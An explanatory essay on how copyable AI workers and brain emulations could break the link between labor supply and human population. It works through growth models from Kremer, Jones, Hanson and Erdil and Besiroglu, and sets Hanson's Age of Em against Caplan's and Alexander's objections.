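# Copyable AI workers and the link between labor supply and human population

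## How population has limited labor and ideas, and what copying would change

Economists count labor, the work people do, among the basic inputs to production, alongside capital (machines, buildings, software) and land. Population size limits how much labor an economy has. It also affects how fast technology improves, because new ideas have so far come from people. AI systems may loosen both limits. An owner can copy an AI system by loading its software onto another computer. If the copies could do most of what people do, the supply of labor would no longer depend on the number of people. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much faster economies would then grow.

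A digital worker is either a running copy of an AI system that does work a person could do or a running brain emulation. A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would, and nobody has built one yet.

### Why investment cannot quickly produce workers

A firm can order more trucks, and a country can build more factories by saving more of its income. Economists call such inputs accumulable because investing output in them yields more of them. Human labor is different, since no amount of spending this year produces a trained engineer next year. Americans born in the 1970s spent almost 14 years in education, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022) in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. At that rate, a child who starts school at six begins work at about twenty, and doctors and scientists start considerably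 later. Countries can school people for longer or draw more of them into paid jobs, and both have helped, but neither can continue indefinitely.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023), describes how labor limits growth. Capital accumulates along with output but labor does not, so labor becomes scarcer and holds output back. Giving every driver a second truck adds very few deliveries. Rich countries have overcome this limit by making each worker more productive, at roughly 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. But that takes new technology, which also depends on population.

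### Kremer's evidence from a million years of population

Ideas are nonrival, which means any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas a truck is rival because only one driver can use it at a time. Working out how to smelt iron takes the same effort however many people then use the method. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them.

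Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines this argument with an older one from Thomas Malthus, that before modern times better technology produced more people rather than richer people. On that assumption, population roughly indicates the level of technology, and the population growth rate should rise in proportion to population size. Such growth is far faster than exponential growth, in which the rate is constant. Historical estimates fit this prediction surprisingly well. The population was about 4 million in 10,000 B.C. and grew about 0.0045% a year. By the year 1 it was 170 million and growing 0.056% a year, and by 1960 it was 3 billion and growing 2% a year. In Kremer's main regression, each additional billion people is associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth.

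The early figures rest on archaeology and a lot of inference, and some other force that kept speeding up might explain the same curve. Kremer's second test avoids part of this problem. Around 10,000 B.C. melting ice raised the seas and cut five regions off from one another. When Europeans restored contact around 1500, the order of technological level matched the order of land area, and so presumably of starting population:

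| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | No boomerangs, fire-making or bone tools |
| Flinders Island | Under 0.01 | None | Its inhabitants had died out |

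If technology were unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. This suggests a link, but four regions are a small sample, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as more species to domesticate. The argument also doesn't apply to individual countries that trade and exchange ideas with others. Kremer remarks that Belgium is rich because it can use technology that other people invented.

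The pattern broke in the 1960s, when the population growth rate began to fall even as population kept rising. (In 1960, three electrical engineers had extrapolated the earlier trend and concluded, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026.) Kremer attributes the slowdown to rising incomes, which led people to have fewer children. The pace of technological progress was harder to explain. In Kremer's simplest equation, technology's growth rate is proportional to population, so progress should have kept accelerating in the postwar decades, but it did not.

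### The idea production function

Jones had already proposed a repair, which Kremer discusses and which many growth economists now use. It is an equation for how researchers turn effort into technology, the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its increase per year, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda) sets the duplication penalty. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas produced per year. At λ = 0.5, it multiplies that number by only about 1.4, because people searching at the same time often find the same things. The exponent φ (phi) represents idea difficulty. It is positive when past discoveries make new ones easier, as the microscope did for biology, and negative when they have used up the easy finds.

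Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = θ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

For growth to be steady, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow at the same pace. Suppose researchers are a fixed share of a population that grows at rate n. The top then grows at λn, and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives the long-run result, which holds whenever φ is below 1:

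long-run growth rate of A = λn / (1 − φ)

With population growth of 1% a year, λ = 1 and φ = −2, technology grows by 1%/3, or about 0.33% a year. Income per person grows at the same rate if a 1% improvement in technology raises output per person by 1%. This rate depends on the population's growth, not its size. With these values, a one-time doubling of the number of researchers would eventually leave technology about 26% higher than otherwise, and growth would then return to 0.33%.

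The value φ = −2 comes from American data. Jones draws on work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with its results and found that effort rose steeply while productivity growth stayed level or fell. The figure is an average for the whole economy, and φ varies widely by field. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the study period as in the early 1970s, yet even that implies a φ of about 0.8. For corn and soybeans, φ is nearer −5 or −6.

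Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, while the theory yields only 0.33%. In Jones's accounting, population growth contributed just 0.3 of those 2 percentage points. A rising share of people in research contributed 0.7, more schooling 0.5, a better match of people and resources to jobs 0.3, and higher employment 0.2. These last four sources must level off at some point, but not necessarily soon. The world has fewer than 10 million researchers among more than 7 billion people, and China and India have only begun to draw on their talent.

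It is uncertain how low growth would then fall. Jones assumes, rather than measures, a value of one third for the ratio λ/(1 − φ). Two studies of large migrations found values from 0.7 to 1.3, which would put long-run growth nearer 1%. Jones suspects, however, that such estimates partly count activity that moved from one region to another.

### What happens when population shrinks

Jones (2022) asked in a companion paper, *The End of Economic Growth?*, what the same equation implies if n is negative. This is a practical question because a stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, and the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain, according to United Nations figures from 2019.

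Simply putting a negative n into the long-run formula would suggest that technology declines. That is wrong for this model, in which people do not forget what they know. Each smaller generation still adds some ideas, but fewer than the last, and the total approaches a ceiling. If population falls at rate η and technology starts out growing at rate g, the ceiling as a multiple of today's technology is:

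(1 + (1 − φ)·g / (λη))^(1/(1−φ))

With g and η both at 1%, λ = 1 and φ = −2, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Another pair of values that fits the same data, λ = 0.75 and φ = −1, gives 1.9. Living standards would end up 60 to 90% above today's and stay there while the population dwindled. Jones calls this the Empty Planet. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, income would stop growing at 2.7 times its present level. Jones does not offer the Empty Planet as a forecast, and he names AI among the things that could keep growth going.

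### What copying would change

Writers tend to list the claimed advantages of digital workers together. *AI and the Economy* (2026), for example, includes tireless operation, almost instant replication, work in many places at once and low marginal cost in a single sentence. It is better to consider copying, cost, speed and shared learning separately, because any of them could hold without the others.

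Training an AI model takes a long and expensive computation, but the result is a file that can be copied, along with its skills. A hospital that wants a hundred more radiologists has to wait for a hundred people to qualify, while the owner of one competent digital radiologist could have a hundred the same day, all with the same training. In Jones's terms, a digital worker's skill is nonrival, like an idea, whereas a person's skill is tied to that person. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes digital workers as like labor in production, because they do tasks that would otherwise need people, and like capital in how they are accumulated and owned.

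Every running copy needs compute, or computing capacity, which is counted in chips or arithmetic operations. Running a trained model to do work is called inference, and it uses compute for as long as the work lasts. Language models read and write in word fragments called tokens, so the price of a token is a convenient price for a unit of AI work. Comparing that price with a wage requires knowing how much running time it takes to produce what one full-time person produces on a given kind of task. That amount is called a human-equivalent worker. If matching a clerk takes a million dollars' worth of chips, copies are too expensive to replace the clerk.

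A digital worker does not need sleep, so it could work all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 2,000 for a person in a full-time job. It may also do more in each hour than a person. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that agents already work faster than people on certain tasks. Increasing researchers' speed does not have the same effect as increasing their number. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce about three times as many ideas a year. The same researchers working ten times faster would produce ten times as many, provided they never had to wait for experiments or anything else. Extra workers cannot shorten a serial bottleneck, which is a step that must finish before the next can begin.

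Shared learning is the least certain of these advantages. A client who hires a person, even a freelancer, has to spend time explaining what they need, and then explain it again to the next person. Copies of one model might avoid this, because whatever one learns could in principle be passed to all the others. This would require the developer to retrain the common model, or the copies to write down what they learned and read one another's notes.

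For the growth of ideas, the important change would be to n, because the number of researchers would follow the growth of compute instead of the birth rate. If digital workers could do everything researchers do and their number rose by 30% a year, the long-run formula with λ = 1 and φ = −2 would give growth of 10% a year instead of 0.33%.

### When one input is abundant and another is not

That calculation assumes that nothing else runs short. How much a shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Take a laboratory that needs analysis and experiments in equal measure and produces one unit of results from one unit of each. Digital workers then multiply the analysis while the experiments stay as they were. The standard formula gives these outputs:

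| σ | 10 times the analysis | 100 times the analysis | Unlimited analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs, σ, is below 1, the scarce input limits output however abundant the other becomes, whereas above 1 the abundant input can sustain growth by itself. Trammell and Korinek report that σ between capital and labor as a whole is currently no higher than 1. They see the central question as whether AI will make machines a close enough substitute for people to raise it above 1.

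### Four positions

The economist Robin Hanson argues that brain emulations could be the first workers anyone can copy, and that their numbers would grow until wages fell close to the cost of running them. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that AI that can broadly replace human labor would make labor an input that can be accumulated. This could plausibly raise growth in world output to about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Others expect compute to replace population as the limit on labor, so that the amount of work an economy can do depends on its stock of chips. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) models production as a set of necessary tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, which means that the tasks not yet automated or improved limit how much the others can add to output.

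## Brain emulations as the first copyable workers

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson asked what would happen to wages and population if people learned to copy a brain before they learned to design an intelligent machine. Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, had spent nine years in AI research. The article contains many of the steps in the arguments that other writers now make about AI models.

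### Porting a brain without understanding it

Hanson guesses that designing intelligence from scratch is extremely hard, so computers may match the brain's processing power well before anyone can write a program that thinks as well as a person. But a programmer can move, or port, an old program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Hanson thinks people could port a brain to a computer in the same way.

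The "language" here is the behavior of the brain's small parts, such as single cells or synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each kind of part changes when its neighbors signal to it. They would then take a brain apart, record every part with its state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. If the parts behave correctly, the whole should respond much as the original person would have, even if nobody knows how a brain stores a memory or plans a sentence. Hanson expects good enough models of the parts to exist because physics and biochemistry work locally, and because brains tolerate small disturbances, so the models can get some details wrong. He leaves open whether the emulation would feel anything.

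If there is no human-level AI, employers still need people for most work, so an emulation that can do a person's job is worth a person's wage. This gives investors a reason to fund the first emulations.

### The contract lawyer's copies

A copy of an emulated lawyer would need no childhood or law school and could start work as soon as it had hardware to run on.

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her spouse, her paintings and her job, and the copy would start without them. She might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends partly on whether it could earn enough to support itself. If wages are well above what it needs for that, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan out of its earnings, so nobody has to give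 it any money.

Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that the hardware to run one copy of an emulated lawyer rents for $10,000 a year, and that she would accept a life with another $5,000 to spend. The first copy earns $85,000 more than she requires, so the lawyer keeps making copies. Each one pushes the wage down a little, and she stops only when it reaches about $15,000. This happens even if every other lawyer finds copying repellent, because one willing person can supply as many lawyers as the market will take.

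Hanson adds that there must be enough such people that they can't conspire to keep their wages high. The wage then falls to near the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has risen, and a large fraction of all lawyers are copies of one person.

Emulations would then move into trades in which none of them has experience, since a copy could borrow to pay for its training. Hanson expects janitors to be safe for longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies. A large family of copies might also lack the variety of thought that creative work needs. Learning a new job would also take time, because people learn most jobs by watching their coworkers, who at first would mostly be ordinary humans working at ordinary speed.

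Hanson accepts that wages would stop falling before they reached bare subsistence if everyone's values stayed as they are, because few capable people today would work for so little. But copying changes which values are common. The people most willing to live cheaply make the most copies, and the copies inherit that willingness. Lenders also prefer these people because they are the most likely to repay. Someone who makes copies just for the pleasure of it eventually runs out of money, so Hanson expects selection to favor whatever earns the best long-term return rather than poverty for its own sake.

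The population of emulations would then grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, as long as somebody financed the hardware. Total wealth would rise while wages fell. People who owned shares or land could stop working and still get richer, but those who had only their labor to sell would need help, which Hanson suggests funding by taxing emulations and copies.

### An economy that doubles every month

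Hanson explains the effect on growth in *Brain emulation economies* (2015). In each era people could increase some inputs easily, but one input stayed scarce, so adding more of the others helped less and less. In an emulation economy, factories could make workers as fast as they make the machines those workers use.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | Sources of food |
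| Farming | About 1,000 years | Good land |
| Industry | About 15 years | Skilled labor |
| Emulations (forecast) | A month or less | Raw materials and space, eventually |

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) works this scenario out at book length, using "em" to mean an emulation. Hanson settles on a doubling time of one month, based on two arguments. The first is that machine shops and factories today need about one to three months to produce as many machines, of similar quality and variety, as they contain, and Hanson expects innovation to shorten this. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes this argument in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. However, the same passage gives 6 to 12 months for designs that would copy themselves almost completely, and an economy has to reproduce its power plants and mines as well as its machine tools.

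The second way is to assume that the next jump in the growth rate will be about as large as the last two, which Hanson estimates would give a doubling time between a week and a month. In the table's rounded figures, growth became 250 times faster with farming and about 67 times faster with industry, which would give a longer doubling time, between three weeks and almost three months. Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson calls the method a weak clue.

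An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Growth of 30% a year, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible for AI, would double output every two years and eight months. Both forecasts rely on labor becoming an input that can be accumulated, a mechanism that Hanson included in a formal growth model in 2001. Because the forecasts differ so widely, we can infer little about the actual growth rate from that mechanism alone.

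### Clans, speeds and short-lived copies

In the book, Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies standard economics. He estimates that almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of about 1,000 people compete for jobs and researchers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

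Higher pay for talent would mostly disappear too. In a passage his colleague Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson points out that the most skilled emulations can be just as plentiful as any others. If firms today hire fewer lawyers and more janitors because lawyers cost more, firms that employ emulations would hire more lawyers. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Their members would be roughly as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions.

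Emulations could also run at different speeds. Brain cells work in parallel, so a computer can run an emulation faster by spreading the simulated cells over more processors. An emulation running ten times as fast costs about ten times as much per hour and does ten times as much work. The book's chapter *Scales* estimates how far this could go. Nerve fibers carry signals at 0.5 to 120 meters per second, while signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. Neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 circuit cycles to work out whether one neuron fires, the emulation would still run about a million times faster than a brain. Energy and cooling could lower the highest affordable speed.

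Slowing an emulation down reduces its cost less than proportionally. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an emulation at half speed needs half the computing power but about the same memory. Below some speed, memory accounts for most of the cost, so slowing down further saves very little.

Hanson expects emulations to typically run about 1,000 times as fast as humans, so a subjective year would pass in under nine hours. He doesn't think this speed would increase growth much, which makes sense if a worker who is 1,000 times faster also costs 1,000 times as much. Speed would help more with coordination. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson described a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. One emulation running 21 times faster could replace the top 21 bosses, who would otherwise need to meet with each other. But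 faster minds also notice shorter delays, so two emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometers of each other to talk without a noticeable lag.

In Hanson's scenario, "spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that start when a workday begins and end or retire by the time it is over. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but what they learn on the job is lost. In the talk, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who makes 1,000 copies of himself each morning. Each does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The remaining copy has the rest of the day off and remembers a life of two-hour workdays. Together the copies do 2,000 hours of plumbing a day, about as much as a full-time person does in a year. Many people would regard ending a copy as death. Hanson compares it to forgetting what happened at a party, and he expects people who accept that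 comparison to fill most of the jobs.

Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, as Fitch notes in an interview with him, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. His more modest claim, which Alexander quotes, is that the analysis should usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% regardless.

### How far brain emulation has come

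Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was still largely theoretical. The roadmap distinguished simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which does so by reproducing the causes inside it. Researchers still use this distinction. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

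Zanichelli and colleagues find large advances since the roadmap. Researchers can now record about a hundred times as much data from living brains. They have mapped all the wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on fish larvae. Models of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, now reproduce some of its behaviors. Researchers have also run simulations that approach the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors, though with heavily simplified neurons.

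The hardest remaining problem is the middle step of Hanson's procedure, working out how each part behaves. A wiring map shows which cells connect but usually lacks the molecular detail that determines how strongly they affect one another, and nobody can yet reliably infer a neuron's behavior from its structure. Recording the behavior directly is also difficult, and no one has captured the individual signals of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. It is also unclear which details matter, since hormones, signaling chemicals and the brain's non-neuronal cells might all be necessary. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

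Hardware would still be expensive at human scale. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which describes running the fly's wiring map on brain-inspired chips, estimates that storing a human brain's connection strengths alone would take about a million gigabytes of memory. Even a simplified human model would need one of the world's largest supercomputers, and at that price an emulated contract lawyer could not work more cheaply than a human one.

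The cost of mapping a brain is also uncertain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research foundation, for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7 to $21 billion, for a total of about $100 to $300 per neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost about $86 billion even at a dollar per neuron, the price that the summary of the 2025 report projects for about 2030.

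Emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more funding could speed it up considerably.

### Caplan's objections and Hanson's replies

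Caplan, who is also an economist at George Mason, calls monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in the book. In his review on Econlib, he argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, including zoning, regulation, natural resources and crucial tasks that emulations do badly and people must do instead. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry, yet people eventually overcame the obstacles that delayed them. Caplan answered in a second Econlib post (2016) that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles, because faster change runs into more of them. He gave the forecast a one-in-a-million chance even if emulations arrive.

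Neither Hanson nor Caplan calculates how much any particular bottleneck would slow growth. Hanson's precedents show that growth can jump by a large factor, but not that it can reach any given speed, since both earlier jumps left doubling times of years or centuries, which gave people time to build roads and change laws. Caplan's one-in-a-million estimate mostly reflects how strange the claim seems to him.

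They also disagree about whether emulations would be free. Caplan asks why firms would copy ambitious, sociable people when they could copy the most obedient ones and own them. In another Econlib post (2016), he writes that docile slaves are the most profitable kind because their owners save the expense of forcing them to work. Hanson thinks that slavery would add little profit when wages are already close to running costs, and that threats of pain motivate people only in the most routine physical work. Caplan objects that the research behind this second claim covers workers who are free to quit, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and succeeded quickly. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either have to expect good treatment afterward or be killed against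 their will.

The dispute matters less for the supply of labor than it seems to. An owner of enslaved emulations would keep adding copies until another one no longer earned back the cost of its hardware, so there would be at least as many workers as in Hanson's version. Slavery would change who receives the income and how the workers live. In his audit of five random pages of the book, Caplan rejected most of what he read but agreed that few ordinary people could earn wages competing with emulations.

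### Alexander's objections

Alexander accepts most of the book's economics but doubts its premise. He argues that human-level AI should arrive before brain emulations because engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. They built cars without imitating muscle, and the first airplanes didn't flap their wings. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in the past 20 years, and they said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. He concluded that human-level AI was centuries away. Alexander objects that Hanson set aside large surveys in which researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years, and that he consulted no neuroscientists about his own estimate that emulation would take roughly a century.

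Alexander was right on this point. Companies already sell the work of AI models by the token, while the largest brains researchers have fully mapped are those of flies. Some people still hope that emulations could supply trusted human thinking while others develop superintelligent AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether emulations could arrive in time.

Alexander also doubts that emulations would stay human. An employer who could adjust a mind directly might give it permanent stimulants, remove its interest in sex, or control its sense of reward, until it could think of nothing except the task. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that such workers would be less productive. Breaks improve performance, a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities, and people who ignore their colleagues tend to lose out to those who don't.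 But these findings are about ordinary people, and experimenters who could rerun the same mind thousands of times might discover changes that no drug trial could. Hanson's reply is more convincing for the early years of his scenario, the period he claims to describe.

### What carries over to AI models

In a 2012 talk, Hanson applied the main argument to any machine that can replace people in most of their work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the same reasoning to AI software, and adds that wages fall unless capital or technology grows enough to compensate. The points about copying and retained skill therefore apply directly to AI software.

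The link between wages and running costs also holds. Zhu (2026) refines it in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents*, arguing that the price of the compute behind each copy anchors the wage, contrary to the common intuition that free copying must push the price of mental work to zero. In Hanson's example, the lawyers' pay falls to the same floor, the rent on their hardware.

An emulation would have all the abilities of its original from the first day, including the ability to learn an unfamiliar job, so it could replace a whole person. But AI models acquire abilities unevenly and can lower wages for some tasks while people remain necessary for others, sometimes within the same job. Hanson's estimates of emulations' speed depend on how brains are built, so they don't apply to AI models.

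An AI model's price, unlike the emulated lawyer's minimum wage, doesn't have to include anything for a life worth living. Hanson needed natural selection to bring that part of the wage down. The decision to copy also moves from the worker to the owner, who doesn't ask for the model's consent. Whether AI models have interests that ought to count is a separate question. Prices then fall only if owners compete. A company with the only competent digital lawyer could limit the number of copies and charge nearly as much as a human lawyer does until a second company offered one.

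## The case that manufactured workers bring explosive growth

Several economists and AI researchers have added digital workers to standard growth models, which lets a growing economy pay for a larger workforce, and found growth of 30% a year or more. The result depends on a few numbers, most of all the price of a digital worker.

### Hanson's model of machine labor

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) starts from a textbook equation for output:

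Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, including people's education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1% more labor yields about 0.25% more output.

Hanson changes only L, which becomes the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. While these machines are too expensive, nobody builds them, and the model describes a familiar economy. Once a machine worker earns its owner as much as an ordinary computer of the same price, investors build as many as the economy can use.

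Before that point, the growth rate is:

growth rate of Y = (a + α·h + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The division represents reinvestment, since extra output buys extra capital, which then produces more output. When machines take over human work, labor's exponent moves to the computers:

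growth rate of Y = (a + (α + γ)·p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

The formula no longer includes human population. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of decline of 34.7% a year.

- Without machine workers: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 4.3%
- With machine workers: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45%

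These are continuous rates too, so an economy growing at 45% ends the year 57% larger. Hanson also considers a world in which people keep some jobs because customers value being served by a human. If those jobs have an exponent of 0.05, growth is still 31%. The last two rows of this table are new calculations on Hanson's formula, with computer prices held constant:

| Case | Growth rate | Time to double |
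|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines do all the work | 45% | 18 months |
| People keep jobs with an exponent of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| No machine workers, constant computer prices | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Machines do all the work, constant computer prices | 4.3% | 16 years |

So most of the jump comes from falling hardware prices, which supply about 41 of the 45 percentage points. In this model, replacing people with machines matters mainly because it ties a quarter of the economy to the one input whose price is falling very fast. If computer prices halved every two and a half years instead of every two, growth would be 37%.

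Hanson's assumption that the exponents add up to 0.77 also holds growth down, because it leaves 0.23 for inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If the exponents added up to 0.95, technology growth of 1% a year would produce output growth of 20% even with constant computer prices. The size of the fixed share therefore matters about as much as computer prices, and that share could rise if machines multiplied while land and minerals did not.

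In the simplest version of the model, machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson also tried a version in which they take over jobs one at a time, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. The results were similar, and the change could still be quick. For example, people's advantage over computers might be three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the list as in the job a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew 22% a year.

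### When output can buy every input

In Hanson's model, technology and computer prices improve on a fixed schedule. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen if neither improved. They use the equation Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3, where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, and L counts both people and digital workers. Doubling the workers and the capital together doubles output.

If investors could buy workers as well as machines, they would add both in proportion. A firm with one factory and 500 digital workers could build a second factory with 500 more and produce twice as much. Nothing gets scarcer relative to anything else, so growth doesn't slow down. Its speed depends on how much of its output the economy saves and how much a new worker costs. Using figures for the American economy in 2019, Erdil and Besiroglu get:

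growth rate ≈ 1,262 · s / c^0.7

Here s is the share of output saved, and c is the dollar cost of the computing equipment and electricity needed to do one person's work. They estimate c from the computing power of the human brain, which Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, put at roughly 10^15 operations per second. At the chip prices they used, c is $15,000. A saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, then gives growth of 30% a year. If the brain does 10^16 operations per second, near the high end of Carlsmith's estimates, c rises to $150,000 and growth falls to 6%.

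The formula ignores wear. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if 30% of the equipment wore out each year, the saving rate would have to be 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. The $15,000 also covers too short a period. They assume that a chip costs $60,000 with its electricity and lasts three years, so $15,000 buys roughly one year of a digital worker's time, and three years cost about $37,500. A rough recalculation, in which a third of the digital workers and 5% of other capital wear out each year, suggests that 30% growth at a 20% saving rate requires a price closer to $7,000 for the three years. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which hardware prices halve every two and a half years. If electricity costs fell as fast, the correction would delay their result by about six years.

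In the model, delays of a few years between saving money and having working equipment also reduce growth to about 60% of what it would otherwise be, from 30% to 18%. That is still several times the growth rate of any rich country today.

High machine prices might only delay explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek point out that a machine worker can become worth building without getting cheaper, because human wages rise. Wages that grow 2% a year double every 35 years, so even an expensive machine eventually costs less than the person it replaces. This requires only that machines able to do all human work can be built at some price.

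A more basic doubt is whether extra workers would make anyone richer. When the human population doubles, output may double too, but twice as many people share it. Digital workers don't consume household goods, so existing people would each have to consume more, which may not be possible with only more of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that bringing everyone in a country up to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. They concede that explosive growth would be considerably harder if AI couldn't also speed up research.

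### Why the growth rate itself would rise

In the argument so far, digital workers only raise the growth rate. If they also do research, the idea production function implies that growth can keep accelerating.

Suppose output has been growing at some rate g, and the economy invests a constant share of it. Its machines and digital workers then also grow at about g. Let d be the effect of those inputs on output, so that d = 1 means that doubling them all doubles output. They add d·g to the growth of output. The number of digital researchers grows at g as well. By the long-run formula, technology then grows at r·g, where r stands for λ/(1 − φ). Adding the two gives:

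new growth rate of output = (r + d) · g

Growth slows with each round of reinvestment if r + d is less than 1 and speeds up if it is more than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take r = 0.32 from the study by Bloom and colleagues. With human workers, capital is the only accumulable input in production, so d is capital's exponent, about 0.3, and the sum is about 0.62. Even if investors could buy research, growth would eventually depend on population again. With digital workers, d is close to 1 and the sum is about 1.32. Growth accelerates whenever d is above 0.68, so even the 0.77 in Hanson's model would be enough.

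This is why many growth models predict acceleration even though they assume that ideas are getting harder to find. In these models, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Taken literally, the equations lead to infinite output at a definite date, which is impossible. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that such a model could describe the economy well until the economy approached those limits.

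The acceleration is slow at first. With d = 1 and the values used earlier, λ = 1 and φ = −2, Erdil and Besiroglu's equations make the growth rate rise with the fourth root of output, so output must become 16 times larger before the growth rate doubles. An economy that started at 6%, as in the case of the $150,000 worker, would need to become about 600 times larger before it reached 30%. The feedback from ideas can therefore sustain an explosion, but whether one starts soon depends more on the cost of digital workers. Chips may help, since they have improved much more readily than the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek put r for semiconductors at about 5, assuming other industries' research did not contribute.

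Hanson had found a much sharper acceleration in 2001, when he tried letting technology improve with production experience. Moving less than 4% of labor's exponent to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving 4% left the model with no steady growth rate. This is too sensitive to be believable, because businesses have automated much work over the past century without anything similar happening. Hanson himself kept to the version with milder acceleration.

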